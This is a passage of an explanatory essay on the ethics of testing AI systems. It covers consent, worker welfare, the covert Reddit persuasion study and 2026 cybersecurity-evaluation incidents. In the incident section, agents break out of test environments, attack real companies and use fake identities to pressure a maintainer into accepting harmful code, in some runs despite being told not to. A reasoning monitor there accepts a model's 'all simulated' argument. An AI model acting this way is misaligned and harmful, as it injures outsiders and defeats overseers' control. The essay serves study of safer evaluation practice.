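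US federal rules let a committee waive consent if a study carries minimal risk, could not practicably go ahead otherwise and does not harm participants' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, the researchers must explain the study afterwards. Some low-risk studies are "exempt" from most of the rules. One exemption covers brief, harmless experiments on the behavior of consenting adults, but it permits deception only if the participants agree beforehand to be misled or kept unaware.

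Company tests often escape review. The federal rules mainly cover research that the government funds or conducts, and they define research as work designed to add to general knowledge. A company that pays for its own test to improve its own product can say that neither description fits. The same experiment may therefore need a committee's approval at a university but not at an online business. Facebook's news-feed experiment made this difference notorious. Gupta and colleagues report proposals that companies set up their own review boards or use outside ones. An internal board would have the same conflict of interest as an internal evaluator, but it would at least require someone to write down the risks before the test.

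### Faces and posts in test data

Face recognition testers came to use photographs of people who had never volunteered. Between 1993 and 1996, the US Defense Department's FERET program built a common test by photographing 1,199 people in arranged sessions. Later tests needed many more faces, and government agencies already had the photographs. For a 2019 study of accuracy across demographic groups, NIST, the US standards agency, used 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The pictures came from arrests, visa applications, applications for immigration benefits and border crossings.

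The study was valuable because it showed that many programs wrongly matched pictures of two different people 10 to 100 times as often when the faces were Asian or African American as when they were white. But visa applicants can hardly refuse to be photographed, and the value of the study does not show that they would have agreed to this use of their photographs. In Slate the same year, Os Keyes, Nikki Stevens and Jacqueline Wernimont objected that NIST's testing also relied on images of sexually exploited children and on arrest photographs of people who had since died. Using the images of children had a humane purpose, since investigators use face recognition to identify victims, but the children could not consent.

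In 2020 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues looked at the problem from the auditor's side in *Saving Face*. Two of them, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, had already shown that commercial programs misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. An audit of this kind needs many pictures of people whom existing collections leave out. Gathering those pictures puts these people's faces into a file that others may copy, so the group the auditors want to protect carries much of the privacy risk. In 2019, for example, IBM released about a million photographs from Flickr to help make face recognition fairer, and many of the people in them did not know. *Saving Face* also warns that if auditors publish the details of an audit, companies may fix only what it measured.

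Some things have improved since then. In February 2025 the European Union banned AI systems that build face-recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras. Later that year Sony AI released FHIBE, a test set of 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. They consented, were paid and can withdraw their pictures. FHIBE shows that a varied test set does not require secrecy, but NIST's study included about four thousand times as many people. FHIBE is too small to show how often a search through millions of faces picks out the wrong person, so governments still have a reason to use official photographs, though they could at least tell applicants that they do.

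Researchers often treat public writing as free to use. *The Benchmark Trap* notes that many datasets come from openly accessible websites, and that critics call this practice extractive and associate it with breaches of license agreements. The people who wrote the posts may also object. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes a paper whose authors retracted it after extensive complaints and apologized for distressing the online community they had studied. They had reported having ethical approval. Such a statement is unusual in research on Reddit. A 2021 study found that only 13.9% of the papers it examined mentioned ethics review. Leaving out usernames gives little protection, because anyone can search for a quoted sentence online.

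### When old patient messages may become test items

The invented hospital's old messages are more sensitive than public posts because patients wrote them in confidence to get care. They are also the best record of how its patients describe their symptoms. Under HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, a hospital can use records to check and improve its own care without asking each patient. Research generally requires the patient's authorization or a waiver from a committee, unless the hospital first removes the identifying details. Testing a chatbot that the hospital plans to use could well count as improving care, but building a benchmark for publication would probably count as research.

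Legal permission does not make the use fair. The hospital has a good case for using old messages without individual consent if it has told patients about the practice and let them opt out, and if someone removes identifying details before the testers see anything. It must also keep control of the messages. Testing the chatbot means sending it the messages, and the chatbot may run on the developer's computers, so the contract should forbid the developer from keeping the messages or training on them. This would also prevent contamination.

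Even after the hospital removes names, a message can still identify its writer, for example if a woman mentions her rare disease and her job as the town's only vet. Patients who write in a less common language are easier to recognize because there are fewer of them, but leaving them out would repeat the mistake of testing mainly in English. *Saving Face* describes this difficulty. The hospital should ask these patients for permission, or pay people who speak the language to write new messages. It should also ask before using messages about abuse, suicide or sexual health, and before publishing anyone's words.

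Staff could instead rewrite old messages, keeping the medical problem and changing the rest. But a careful writer may remove the vagueness that made a message a good test. Adapted questions can also stop making sense, as Hamna and colleagues found in India.

### People who write and label the items

Unlike the people in the data, workers who write questions and grade answers have agreed to take part. Their agreement means less if they need the money and cannot negotiate the terms. *The Benchmark Trap* describes this work as often isolated and distressing, with low and unstable pay. It adds that workers follow strict instructions under close supervision, so their labels are likely to reflect the client's judgement instead of their own.

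In a 2018 paper, Kotaro Hara and colleagues analyzed records of 3.8 million tasks by 2,676 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where researchers and companies post small tasks. The median worker earned about $2 an hour, and only 4% earned more than the federal minimum wage of $7.25. One reason is that the calculation included time spent looking for tasks and doing work that went unpaid. A hospital that set its rate by timing a nurse at the task would overlook that time. The figures are old and cover many kinds of task, so they don't show what someone who grades medical answers earns today.

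Much of the evidence about distress comes from closely related jobs. In 2023 TIME reported that workers in Kenya took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling violent and sexual text for an OpenAI safety filter. All four workers it interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally, but four interviews can't show how common this is. Ruth Spence and colleagues surveyed just over 200 content moderators, who decide which posts to remove from websites, and reported in 2024 that more than a quarter had moderate to severe psychological distress. A single survey can't establish that the work caused the distress. Someone who grades advice about sore throats also sees far less disturbing material than these workers do.

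Evidence supports some protections. In 2019, Sowmya Karunakaran and Rashmi Ramakrishan tested two at Google with people who reviewed images as part of their normal work. Showing the images in shades of grey reduced their emotional impact, but blurring them completely made the job difficult. Neither method helps someone who has to read a disturbing message closely enough to grade it.

For text, the hospital can warn workers before they accept the job, let them skip an item without losing pay, and limit how long they spend on the worst material. It should pay for training and for time spent disputing a rejected answer. Readers need to know who graded the answers, but Kraft and colleagues rarely found this information in the benchmark papers they examined. If the hospital hires only a handful of people, publishing each one's age, gender and ethnicity could identify them, so it should publish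 summary figures instead to protect their privacy.

### People who red-team

Red-teamers have to write harmful material as well as read it. To find out whether the invented chatbot would help a man control his wife by withholding her medication, someone has to write as that man and keep trying when the chatbot refuses. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, published in 2025, Sachin Pendse and colleagues argue that playing such roles can itself cause psychological harm. They look for remedies in the practices of actors, therapists, conflict photographers and content moderators. Their suggestions are plausible but remain proposals. A routine that helps an actor leave a role behind may do less for a contractor who writes abuse all day.

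The burden can also fall on a few people. In a study published in 2022, Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic collected 38,961 attacks on language models from 324 paid workers. Roughly 50 of those workers produced about 80% of the attacks. A manager would learn little about the strain on those 50 from the average number of attacks per worker. The hospital should therefore track each red-teamer's hours on disturbing subjects, and let people turn down a subject without explaining why. A tester who has survived domestic violence should not have to disclose it to avoid playing an abuser.

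Red-teamers need privacy too. Some researchers test image-recognition systems by wearing T-shirts or glasses designed to fool them, and Gupta and colleagues cite a complaint that such studies have shown the testers' faces unblurred. Written attacks carry a similar risk. If a transcript of a named nurse asking how to poison a patient circulated without an explanation, it could do her lasting damage, so the hospital should store names separately from transcripts.

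### The Reddit experiment

People whose reactions a test measures have the strongest claim to informed consent, because the test acts on them directly. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI to try to change the opinions of people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post an opinion there, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind.

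In *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers assigned each post at random to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, language models saw only the post. In the personalized condition, another model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. In the third condition, a model trained on comments that had won deltas imitated the forum's style. The system wrote 16 drafts for each post, and a language model picked the best in a knockout tournament. A semi-automated account then posted the winner after a random delay of 10 minutes to three hours.

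Counts of the comments differ. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, while Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, found 1,532 comments in the archive that the forum's moderators released. The researchers who ran the experiment analyzed 478 posts, because they discarded those that were later deleted. Personalized comments won deltas 18% of the time, generic ones 17% and those in the forum's style 9%, compared with 3% for human comments.

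Many of the comments contained lies. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes accounts that claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter and a worker at a domestic violence shelter. Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to classify the archive and found that 42.9% of the comments claimed some identity or personal experience. The researchers had also falsely told the profiling model that the users had consented, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. They said they had read every comment to make sure it was harmless, so they presumably judged what they posted as a rape survivor to be harmless too.

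Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the researchers applied to an ethics committee in April 2024 for review of four related studies. The committee called the Reddit study "exceptionally challenging" and gave them non-binding advice to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and obey the platform's rules. The researchers broke the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, yet wrote that the committee had approved the study. The moderators also complained that the researchers had switched to personalized arguments without going back to the committee.

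The researchers contacted the moderators on March 17, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told the forum on April 26. The researchers said that disclosure would have made the study "unfeasible" and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. The university formally warned the principal investigator but at first defended publication, calling the risks minimal. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the information scientist Casey Fiesler, who replied that manipulating people through deception and without consent "is not 'low risk'". Another researcher feared that people may stop debating on the forum if they suspect that they are arguing with machines.

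Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. The researchers then apologized in full, decided not to publish and permanently stopped using the data. The ethics committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand. Zurich's data protection commissioner told Swissinfo she was concerned about the profiling of users but had not yet opened a formal investigation.

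The defense has some merit, because people who want to manipulate voters will not ask for consent, and the public needs to know how well they might succeed. But this justifies at most concealing that a machine wrote the comments, not inventing a rape survivor or guessing a stranger's ethnicity from old posts. The profiling also produced no clear benefit, since the difference between 18% and 17% is well within the margin of error. The researchers could not have known this in advance, but they could have tried the less intrusive version first.

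Secrecy also did not guarantee a clear result. The researchers lost more than half of their posts to deletion, and forum members doubted that the researchers could tell whether they were persuading people or other bots. Because the comments mixed arguments with false life stories, users could have awarded a delta for either. Jaidka and Ahmed conclude that future guidelines may need to require consultation with communities, because the harm goes beyond individuals. Moderators cannot consent on behalf of every user, but they can refuse to allow a study. If researchers expect a refusal, they have a reason to redesign the study rather than avoid asking.

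### Testing people who know about the test

Telling people about a test can spoil the result in two ways. People who know they are being observed may behave differently, as *Can AI Change Your View?* points out. Asking for volunteers also changes who takes part, which Gupta and colleagues give as a reason an opt-in experiment may yield less information. For example, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) invited 4.97 million registered voters in three US states to join the experiment reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, and 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. Democrats made up 39.3% of the voters on the states' files but 51.5% of the people in the experiment.

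Nevertheless, Velez and colleagues studied covert persuasion with consent. They told participants that they might encounter persuasive information, and paid them to use a general-purpose chatbot. For eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used the ordinary chatbot, and some of these finished with one openly persuasive conversation. The researchers also set up alerts so they could respond to unsafe exchanges. Review boards at Yale and Columbia judged the study exempt.

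The covert arguments shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of the single open conversation (0.36). Velez and colleagues acknowledge that participants knew they were in a study, which may have made them more wary. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the people who had the open conversation received the same warning. The experiment does not show what the Zurich researchers would have found with consent, since the topics and the form of persuasion were different. But it counters the claim that researchers can study covert persuasion only if participants know nothing.

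Other researchers withhold a single fact. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), participants consented to a conversation without knowing whether their partner was a person or a machine. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) describes debriefing participants after the experiment by telling them who the persuader had been and the correct answers to the factual questions. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), the consent form warned that information might be inaccurate, and everyone the AI had tried to convince of a conspiracy received a correction before leaving. Debriefing can correct a false belief, but it cannot give people back the chance to refuse, so it should supplement consent rather than replace it.

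The invented hospital could recruit volunteers on similar terms. It would have to tell them beforehand that the chatbot may give wrong advice and that the hospital won't say which answers were wrong until the end. They would act out written scenarios instead of asking about their own symptoms, and a clinician would correct any bad advice before they went home.

A trial with real patients must also be fair to those who do not get the chatbot. Gupta and colleagues cite medical guidelines that allow researchers to give some patients a placebo, an inactive treatment, when no proven treatment exists or when going without one causes at most temporary discomfort. Chest pain meets neither condition, so the hospital must keep its nurse advice line open to the comparison group, even though the chatbot would look better next to no service at all.

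## Deciding whether a risky test should be run, and protecting outsiders

Consent and fair pay protect the people who take part in a test, but a test can still be too dangerous to run, even with willing volunteers, and it can hurt people who were never asked for their consent. Before the invented hospital group connects its chatbot to any patient, someone has to weigh what the group would learn against the harm the test might do.

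### A formula for choosing a test

Gupta and colleagues borrow a method from decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. A team lists the evaluations it could run, gives each one a number called its utility, and picks the one with the highest. The utility of an evaluation *a* is

*u*(*a*) = E[IG(*a*)] − Σⱼ *w*ⱼ E[EHⱼ(*a*)] − E[cost(*a*)]

IG(*a*) is the information gain, or what the team learns about the difference between how the system should behave and how it does. EHⱼ(*a*) is the ethical harm that the evaluation does to the *j*th value on the team's list, such as privacy or fairness. The weight *w*ⱼ expresses how much that value matters, and Σ adds up the weighted harms. The cost includes money, labor and time. The E in front of each term stands for expectation, an average over the possible outcomes, with more likely ones counting for more. The team needs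 expectations because it has to choose before it knows how any of the tests will turn out.

Suppose the hospital group is considering two tests. In an unannounced live trial, the chatbot would answer some of the patients who write in for advice, and nobody would tell them. In an opt-in pilot, only patients who had agreed to try an experimental chatbot would use it. The managers estimate the gain, harm and cost of each test in arbitrary units and, for simplicity, weight all harms equally.

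| Test | Information gain | Harm | Cost | Utility if the weight is 1 | Utility if the weight is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unannounced live trial | 100 | 40 | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| Opt-in pilot | 70 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 30 |

The live trial has the larger gain because it would include patients who would never volunteer. The pilot costs more because staff have to recruit people and explain the risks. If *w* is the weight the group gives to harm, the live trial's utility is 90 − 40*w* and the pilot's is 50 − 10*w*. With a weight of 1, the live trial wins by 50 to 40, and with a weight of 2, the pilot wins by 30 to 10. The two are equal when *w* is 4/3, so a group with a weight between 4/3 and 5 should choose the pilot. Above 5, both utilities are negative and the group would do better to run neither test, but the comparison will show this only if the managers included "no test" as an option.

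The figures are much less certain than the arithmetic, since no unit measures both what a test reveals about a chatbot and how much it frightens a patient. Gupta and colleagues offer the formula as a way to think about the choice and do not expect it to make the choice easy. They add that a team planning its first evaluation may have little basis for any estimate, and suggest looking at how similar systems fared, then updating the estimates as results come in. Small errors can change the decision. At a weight of 1 the live trial is only 10 units ahead, so a manager who had overestimated its gain by slightly more than that would pick the wrong test. The formula is still useful for locating a disagreement. If two managers accept the same estimates but prefer different tests, they must be using different weights and can focus their discussion on those.

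Gupta and colleagues give a second version of the formula, which replaces the information gain with the improvement the team can expect from acting on the results. This can change which test scores higher. If the managers would make the same decision after either test, the extra 30 units of information from the live trial have no value to them, and the pilot scores higher, 40 to 20, even at a weight of 1.

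### Who sets the weight and who bears the harm

Weights can express a team's own priorities or a regulator's requirements. If the managers set them, people who want the chatbot running by winter decide how much a patient's injury counts against their schedule, and they lose nothing personally by setting that weight low. No calculation can supply a neutral weight, but someone with less to gain from the launch could choose it after hearing from patients.

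Gupta and colleagues recommend outside review boards, above all for tests on people who have not consented. They want the boards to examine plans in advance, since audits usually come after the harm. They compare this with American environmental law, which since 1970 has required federal agencies to study and document the environmental effects of major decisions before making them, although it does not oblige them to choose the least damaging option. Critics complain that the predictions are often inaccurate, that agencies seldom check them afterwards, that exemptions have become loopholes, and that the reviews delay clean-energy projects. Review boards for AI tests could easily develop the same faults. The hospital's board could avoid one of them by comparing, after the trial, the harm that occurred with the harm the managers predicted.

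The board could also help by fixing the weight before anyone estimates the gain and harm. The managers then couldn't adjust the weight to favor the test they wanted, though they could still make optimistic estimates.

A single figure for harm also doesn't show who suffers it. The 40 units in the live trial might represent slight annoyance for thousands of patients or one missed heart attack. They might fall mostly on patients who write in a second language. The formula gives these possibilities the same value because it averages over people as well as outcomes. The hospital can correct this by estimating the harm separately for each group of patients and for outsiders, such as people who wait longer in the emergency department because the chatbot has sent healthy people there.

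It seems reasonable to demand a larger gain before exposing outsiders to the same danger as volunteers, even though an injury hurts just as much whoever suffers it. Volunteers have judged the risk acceptable for themselves, and some of them hope to benefit, while outsiders have had no such choice and usually get nothing in return.

### Harms that no gain can justify

Under the formula, a large enough expected gain justifies any harm. Many people would say some tests are wrong no matter how much the testers would learn. Gupta and colleagues mention an alternative that partly addresses this concern, in which a team first rejects every test whose expected harm is above a fixed limit and then chooses among the rest.

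Medical ethics has long set limits on experiments while also weighing their risks against their benefits. American judges set out the Nuremberg Code in 1947, at the end of the trial of Nazi doctors. It forbids experiments that researchers have reason to believe will kill or disable someone, except perhaps when doctors experiment on themselves. It also requires that the risk never exceed the humanitarian importance of the problem the experiment is meant to solve.

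However, it is hard to set a limit on acceptable risk. A rule against any risk of death would end the testing of medicines and ambulances, and a chatbot that advises enough patients will sooner or later advise one of them badly. Ruling out certain kinds of conduct is easier, because the hospital can be sure of keeping such rules but can only guess at the number of injuries. It could decide never to conceal an experimental source of advice from patients whom a wrong answer could seriously injure, and never to withdraw care known to work.

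The first rule forbids the unannounced trial at any weight. Such a rigid rule might do more harm than good in an emergency where a secret trial could save many lives, but the hospital is not in that position. It has an open alternative that offers 70 of the 100 units, and it would have to explain why the other 30 were worth deceiving sick people.

### When people disagree about the harm

Facebook's 2012 experiment on its users' emotions shows how hard it can be to estimate a test's harm. Facebook hid some cheerful posts by friends from one group of users, and some gloomy ones from another. It was not obvious beforehand which group would be worse off, so the researchers could hardly have estimated the harm reliably. Critics assumed that the first group would suffer, but some earlier research had found that other people's happy posts make readers envious.

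The defenders who accused the critics of an "A/B illusion" had this uncertainty in mind. Their argument lowers the formula's estimate of harm to people's moods, but it doesn't reduce the separate harm of using people as research subjects without their consent.

Gupta and colleagues describe the public anger as a loss of utility that another design, such as asking for volunteers, might have prevented. The anger was a loss for Facebook, but counting it as the harm would make an undiscovered experiment look better because it caused no anger. A company would then have a reason to hide its experiments more carefully. The hospital should count the wrong it does to patients whether or not they are likely to find out.

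### When testers misjudge the risk

People agreed that Microsoft's Twitter chatbot Tay did harm, but Microsoft had not expected it. The company had tested Tay and was reassured by XiaoIce, a similar chatbot already popular in China. Microsoft's Peter Lee later wrote that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but overlooked the one that occurred.

Estimating an average is particularly unreliable when some users are hostile, because people who want to embarrass a company will search for the weakness its testers missed. Gupta and colleagues contrast Tay with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's practice of considering the whole range of possible accidents and requiring extra safety margins where estimates are uncertain. The equivalent for a chatbot is to limit the damage from a wrong estimate by starting with a small group of users while staff watch the conversations and can switch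 the system off. The hospital needs such limits more than Microsoft did, because a patient who has stayed at home with a heart attack may die.

Tests of self-driving cars on public roads have a better justification than Tay's launch had. Driving involves rare events that are difficult to simulate, such as bad weather, erratic drivers and objects in the road. Engineers also learn from the moments when the system hands control back to the human driver. Critics of Tesla's road tests mostly object that a company might put its cars on the road before it has finished safer tests that could reveal the worst faults. One proposal is to require cars to pass a vision test, showing that they can recognize pedestrians and other vehicles, before they drive among them.

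Companies might skip safer tests partly to save money. A crash-test dummy can cost from about $100,000 to $1 million. Car manufacturers buy them partly because American courts began in the late 1960s to hold manufacturers liable for injuries that a car's design had made worse. A company that tests on public roads saves the cost of some offline testing but exposes other road users to danger. Liability partly corrects this incentive by making the company pay for some of that danger, but it compensates people only after a crash.

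### Cybersecurity tests that reached real people

Developers and governments test whether AI models can break into computer systems to learn what safeguards a model needs before release. In a typical test, the model works as an agent, carrying out a long series of steps with software tools and little supervision. It receives a fictional scenario and has to find a piece of data hidden on a simulated network. The testers usually switch off the filters that would block such requests from ordinary customers, because they want to know the most the model can do. Because the companies and people in the scenario are invented, the expected harm to outsiders seems close to zero.

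On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. A week later, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems.

AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes 122 runs of one challenge with seven models. In 10 of them, an agent took actions outside the test against real people and organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two in a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used several false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment, and AISI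 found no resulting damage.

Anthropic meanwhile searched the records of its own tests and had found four incidents by September, which it describes in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The incidents involved seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

| Model | What it did | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target | The company, including a database with several hundred rows of live data |
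| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software in a public repository, where it stayed for about an hour | The owners of 15 systems that installed it, including a security company whose systems the model then entered |
| An internal research model | Searched about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it recognized the target as real | That company |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Third parties that Anthropic has notified but not named |

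Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) states that the two affected organizations the company had reached by late July had not noticed anything. They learned they had been part of a test only because the tester told them.

#### What went wrong

The arrangements for the tests were partly to blame. AISI had connected its agents to the internet so that they could download tools. This had seemed an acceptable risk with earlier models, and AISI admits that it did not reconsider quickly enough as the models improved. Anthropic had meant its tests to be offline and told the models that they were, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the test environments, left the connection open. Neither tester had told the models which systems were out of bounds. Some of AISI's tasks also contained a mistake that made them appear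 impossible to solve as intended, although agents misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

Nobody monitored the tests closely enough while they ran. AISI's general security monitoring raised an alert on July 28, three days after the first unauthorized action. Anthropic found its incidents only when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look.

It is harder to say how much the models were to blame. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, which had apparently mistaken real systems for simulated ones. It withdrew that explanation in September, writing that it had relied too much on what the models stated about their own beliefs. When its researchers replayed the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the setting was real, the model still went ahead and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic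 now attributes the behavior to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness in pursuit of a task.

Similar experiments at AISI support the same conclusion. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers restarted the task from a summary of the model's earlier work, with added evidence that the maintainer was a real person. Mythos 5 often continued the attack even in versions where it said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm real people. When the researchers also explicitly told it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 attempts. Five other models of the seven they tested showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions, though the size of the gap depended on how the researchers phrased the question.

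Faulty test arrangements and faulty models can both contribute to the same incident. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended, and this is probably true. But a tester who concluded that the models were sound might restore the internet connection and add an instruction not to attack outsiders. AISI's experiments suggest that this instruction would work most of the time, which is not good enough when a test consists of hundreds of runs. AISI (2026) sensibly concludes that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves.

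#### Whether anyone was wronged

AISI's finding that its incident did no real-world harm is reassuring, but the test may still have wronged people. The maintainer had to deal with a series of invented people seeking approval for dangerous code, and his or her caution became the last safeguard in a government experiment the maintainer knew nothing about. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. A driver who runs a red light has risked other people's lives even if nobody is hit, although AISI did not know it was taking a risk.

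The incidents revealed a danger that earlier tests had missed, and Anthropic concedes that its checks before release had not warned it of misbehavior this severe. But the testers had not planned to learn this, so the discovery does not justify how they ran the tests. They could also have learned much of it more safely. Järviniemi and colleagues later built 100 simulated scenarios and ran eight models through them, using software without internet access to imitate the outside world. Other models also attacked the simulated outsiders, and no real person was involved.

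A model may recognize a simulation and behave better or worse than it would elsewhere. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of part of their analysis because it identified the setting as simulated too often for them to trust the results. Like the hospital's opt-in pilot, a sealed test therefore gives somewhat less information but harms fewer people. Testers who want more realism can try to improve the simulation before using a live connection.

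#### What the testers changed

AISI ended all the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert. It worked with GitHub, the website that hosts the software project, to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the people they had contacted. It has since searched about 40,000 records of earlier tests for similar behavior, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. It also paused its most dangerous cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that most testing could resume around the start of October, after AISI had tightened its control of internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run, and reconsidered how it designs tasks. Staff must now justify an internet connection for each test, whereas cybersecurity tests previously had one by default.

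Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million records and found no further case as serious as the four. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely relied on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. It paused cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, both its own and those that outside partners run, and added an automatic monitor that blocks an attempt to leave the environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside partners that test such models with reduced safeguards must now commit to a set of practices:

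- Keep the test offline by default, and confirm this before every evaluation.
- Let the model look for weaknesses in the test environment first, under close supervision.
- Check that the task has a solution.
- State which targets and actions are allowed, in the form of instructions.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run, and stop it if it goes out of bounds.

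The fourth of these corrects a small mistake. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, so when a model found a working connection, it had a reason to treat the connection as part of the simulation. An instruction not to use the internet would have applied whether or not a connection existed.

Monitoring has weaknesses. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after a run, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it would have accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. A monitor that checks the model's actions is harder to mislead with such arguments. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a warning from Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that detection after the fact "will not be enough".

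METR (2026) announced in August that a first scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents attacking third parties. METR has also agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, with access to records and staff. An outside investigation is useful because so far the public knows about the incidents mainly from the organizations that caused them.

In ABC News' *AI models used fake identities to trick humans in cyberattack* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both said that testers need stronger shared practices. Australia's government published some in November in *Securing AI testing environments*, which is for organizations that test the cybersecurity abilities of AI agents, especially where the agents can run code or use networks, or where testers have reduced a model's safeguards. *Securing AI testing environments* recommends that testers work out in advance how an agent could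 misuse its tools, permissions or network access. It also recommends giving the agent as few permissions as possible, using passwords and keys that expire soon and that staff can cancel quickly, and rehearsing an emergency shutdown to check that it works.

The Australian guidance warns against relying only on written instructions or a model's built-in safeguards, which fits what happened in Britain. It addresses the senior managers who authorize tests as well as the technicians who run them, which is important because accepting a risk to outsiders is not a technical decision. However, the guidance is voluntary. It is concerned with containing agents and offers less help in first deciding whether a test is worth running.

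### Whether a test can wrong the model

Red-teamers insult, threaten and deceive models for hours, which would be cruel if the models could suffer. No one knows whether they can, and Anthropic has said it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning that their interests matter for their own sake. Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models. The ban covers only extreme cases and exempts research, so it leaves most testing unchanged. The exemption makes sense if the aim is to stop pointless cruelty, since red-teaming has a purpose. But a purpose alone does not justify experiments on people or animals, and if models do have interests, research is where they would most need protection. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, argues that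 AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. He has also called protecting their welfare "very dangerous", because he thinks models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control. That objection applies to how developers train models, and testers could avoid needless abuse without telling a model anything about its welfare. Given how little anyone knows, it would be wrong to spare a model by giving up a test that protects patients, but a team that already has its answer loses nothing by ending an abusive conversation.

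### Protecting outsiders from the hospital's test

The invented chatbot could also affect outsiders, even though it won't break into anybody's computers. Suppose the hospital group wants the chatbot to be able to request an ambulance itself, and a red-teamer plays a man with crushing chest pain. If the test version is connected to the real dispatch service, the chatbot may do exactly what it should and send a crew to an address where nobody is ill. Someone who has collapsed would then have to wait for another crew. The testers might not learn of the delay for days, because the conversation would look like a success.

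The hospital should replace the dispatch service with an imitation that records requests and sends nothing. Telling the chatbot that it is being tested would be a poor substitute and might change how it answers. Before the first session, a technician should send a request through the test version and confirm that the real dispatch service receives nothing. The hospital should take the same precautions with appointment books, prescriptions and messages to family doctors.

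Once scripted tests have gone well, the opt-in pilot could begin with a few patients, during hours when extra nurses are on duty. The nurses should see the conversations as they happen and be able to take over. Nearby emergency departments should know about the pilot so that they can report a sudden increase in patients sent by the chatbot. The review board should decide in advance how many needless visits or missed emergencies would end the pilot, because managers who see promising results will find reasons to continue.

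The board should also review the plan whenever the developer updates the model or the hospital lets the chatbot do something new. AISI's judgement about internet access had been reasonable for earlier models, but nobody had set a date to reconsider it. The nurse on duty at night needs the authority to stop the trial without calling a manager first.

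## Scoring and comparing systems fairly

Suppose the hypothetical hospital group has finished its tests and is comparing several chatbots, using its own results and the scores that developers advertise. It could still buy the wrong chatbot even if every score is accurate. For instance, one model's training data may have included the test questions, and another model's developer may have tried ten versions and published only the best result.

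### Contamination

A model trained on test items can answer them from memory. Developers often include these items by accident, because they train models on vast amounts of public text and code, and test authors publish their items online.

SWE-bench Verified, for a time a standard test of programming ability, has 500 tasks drawn from real bugs in 12 open-source projects. A model reads a description of the bug and changes the code, which must pass hidden checks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how the company came to distrust the scores. Its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One task required a setting missing from the description, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software.

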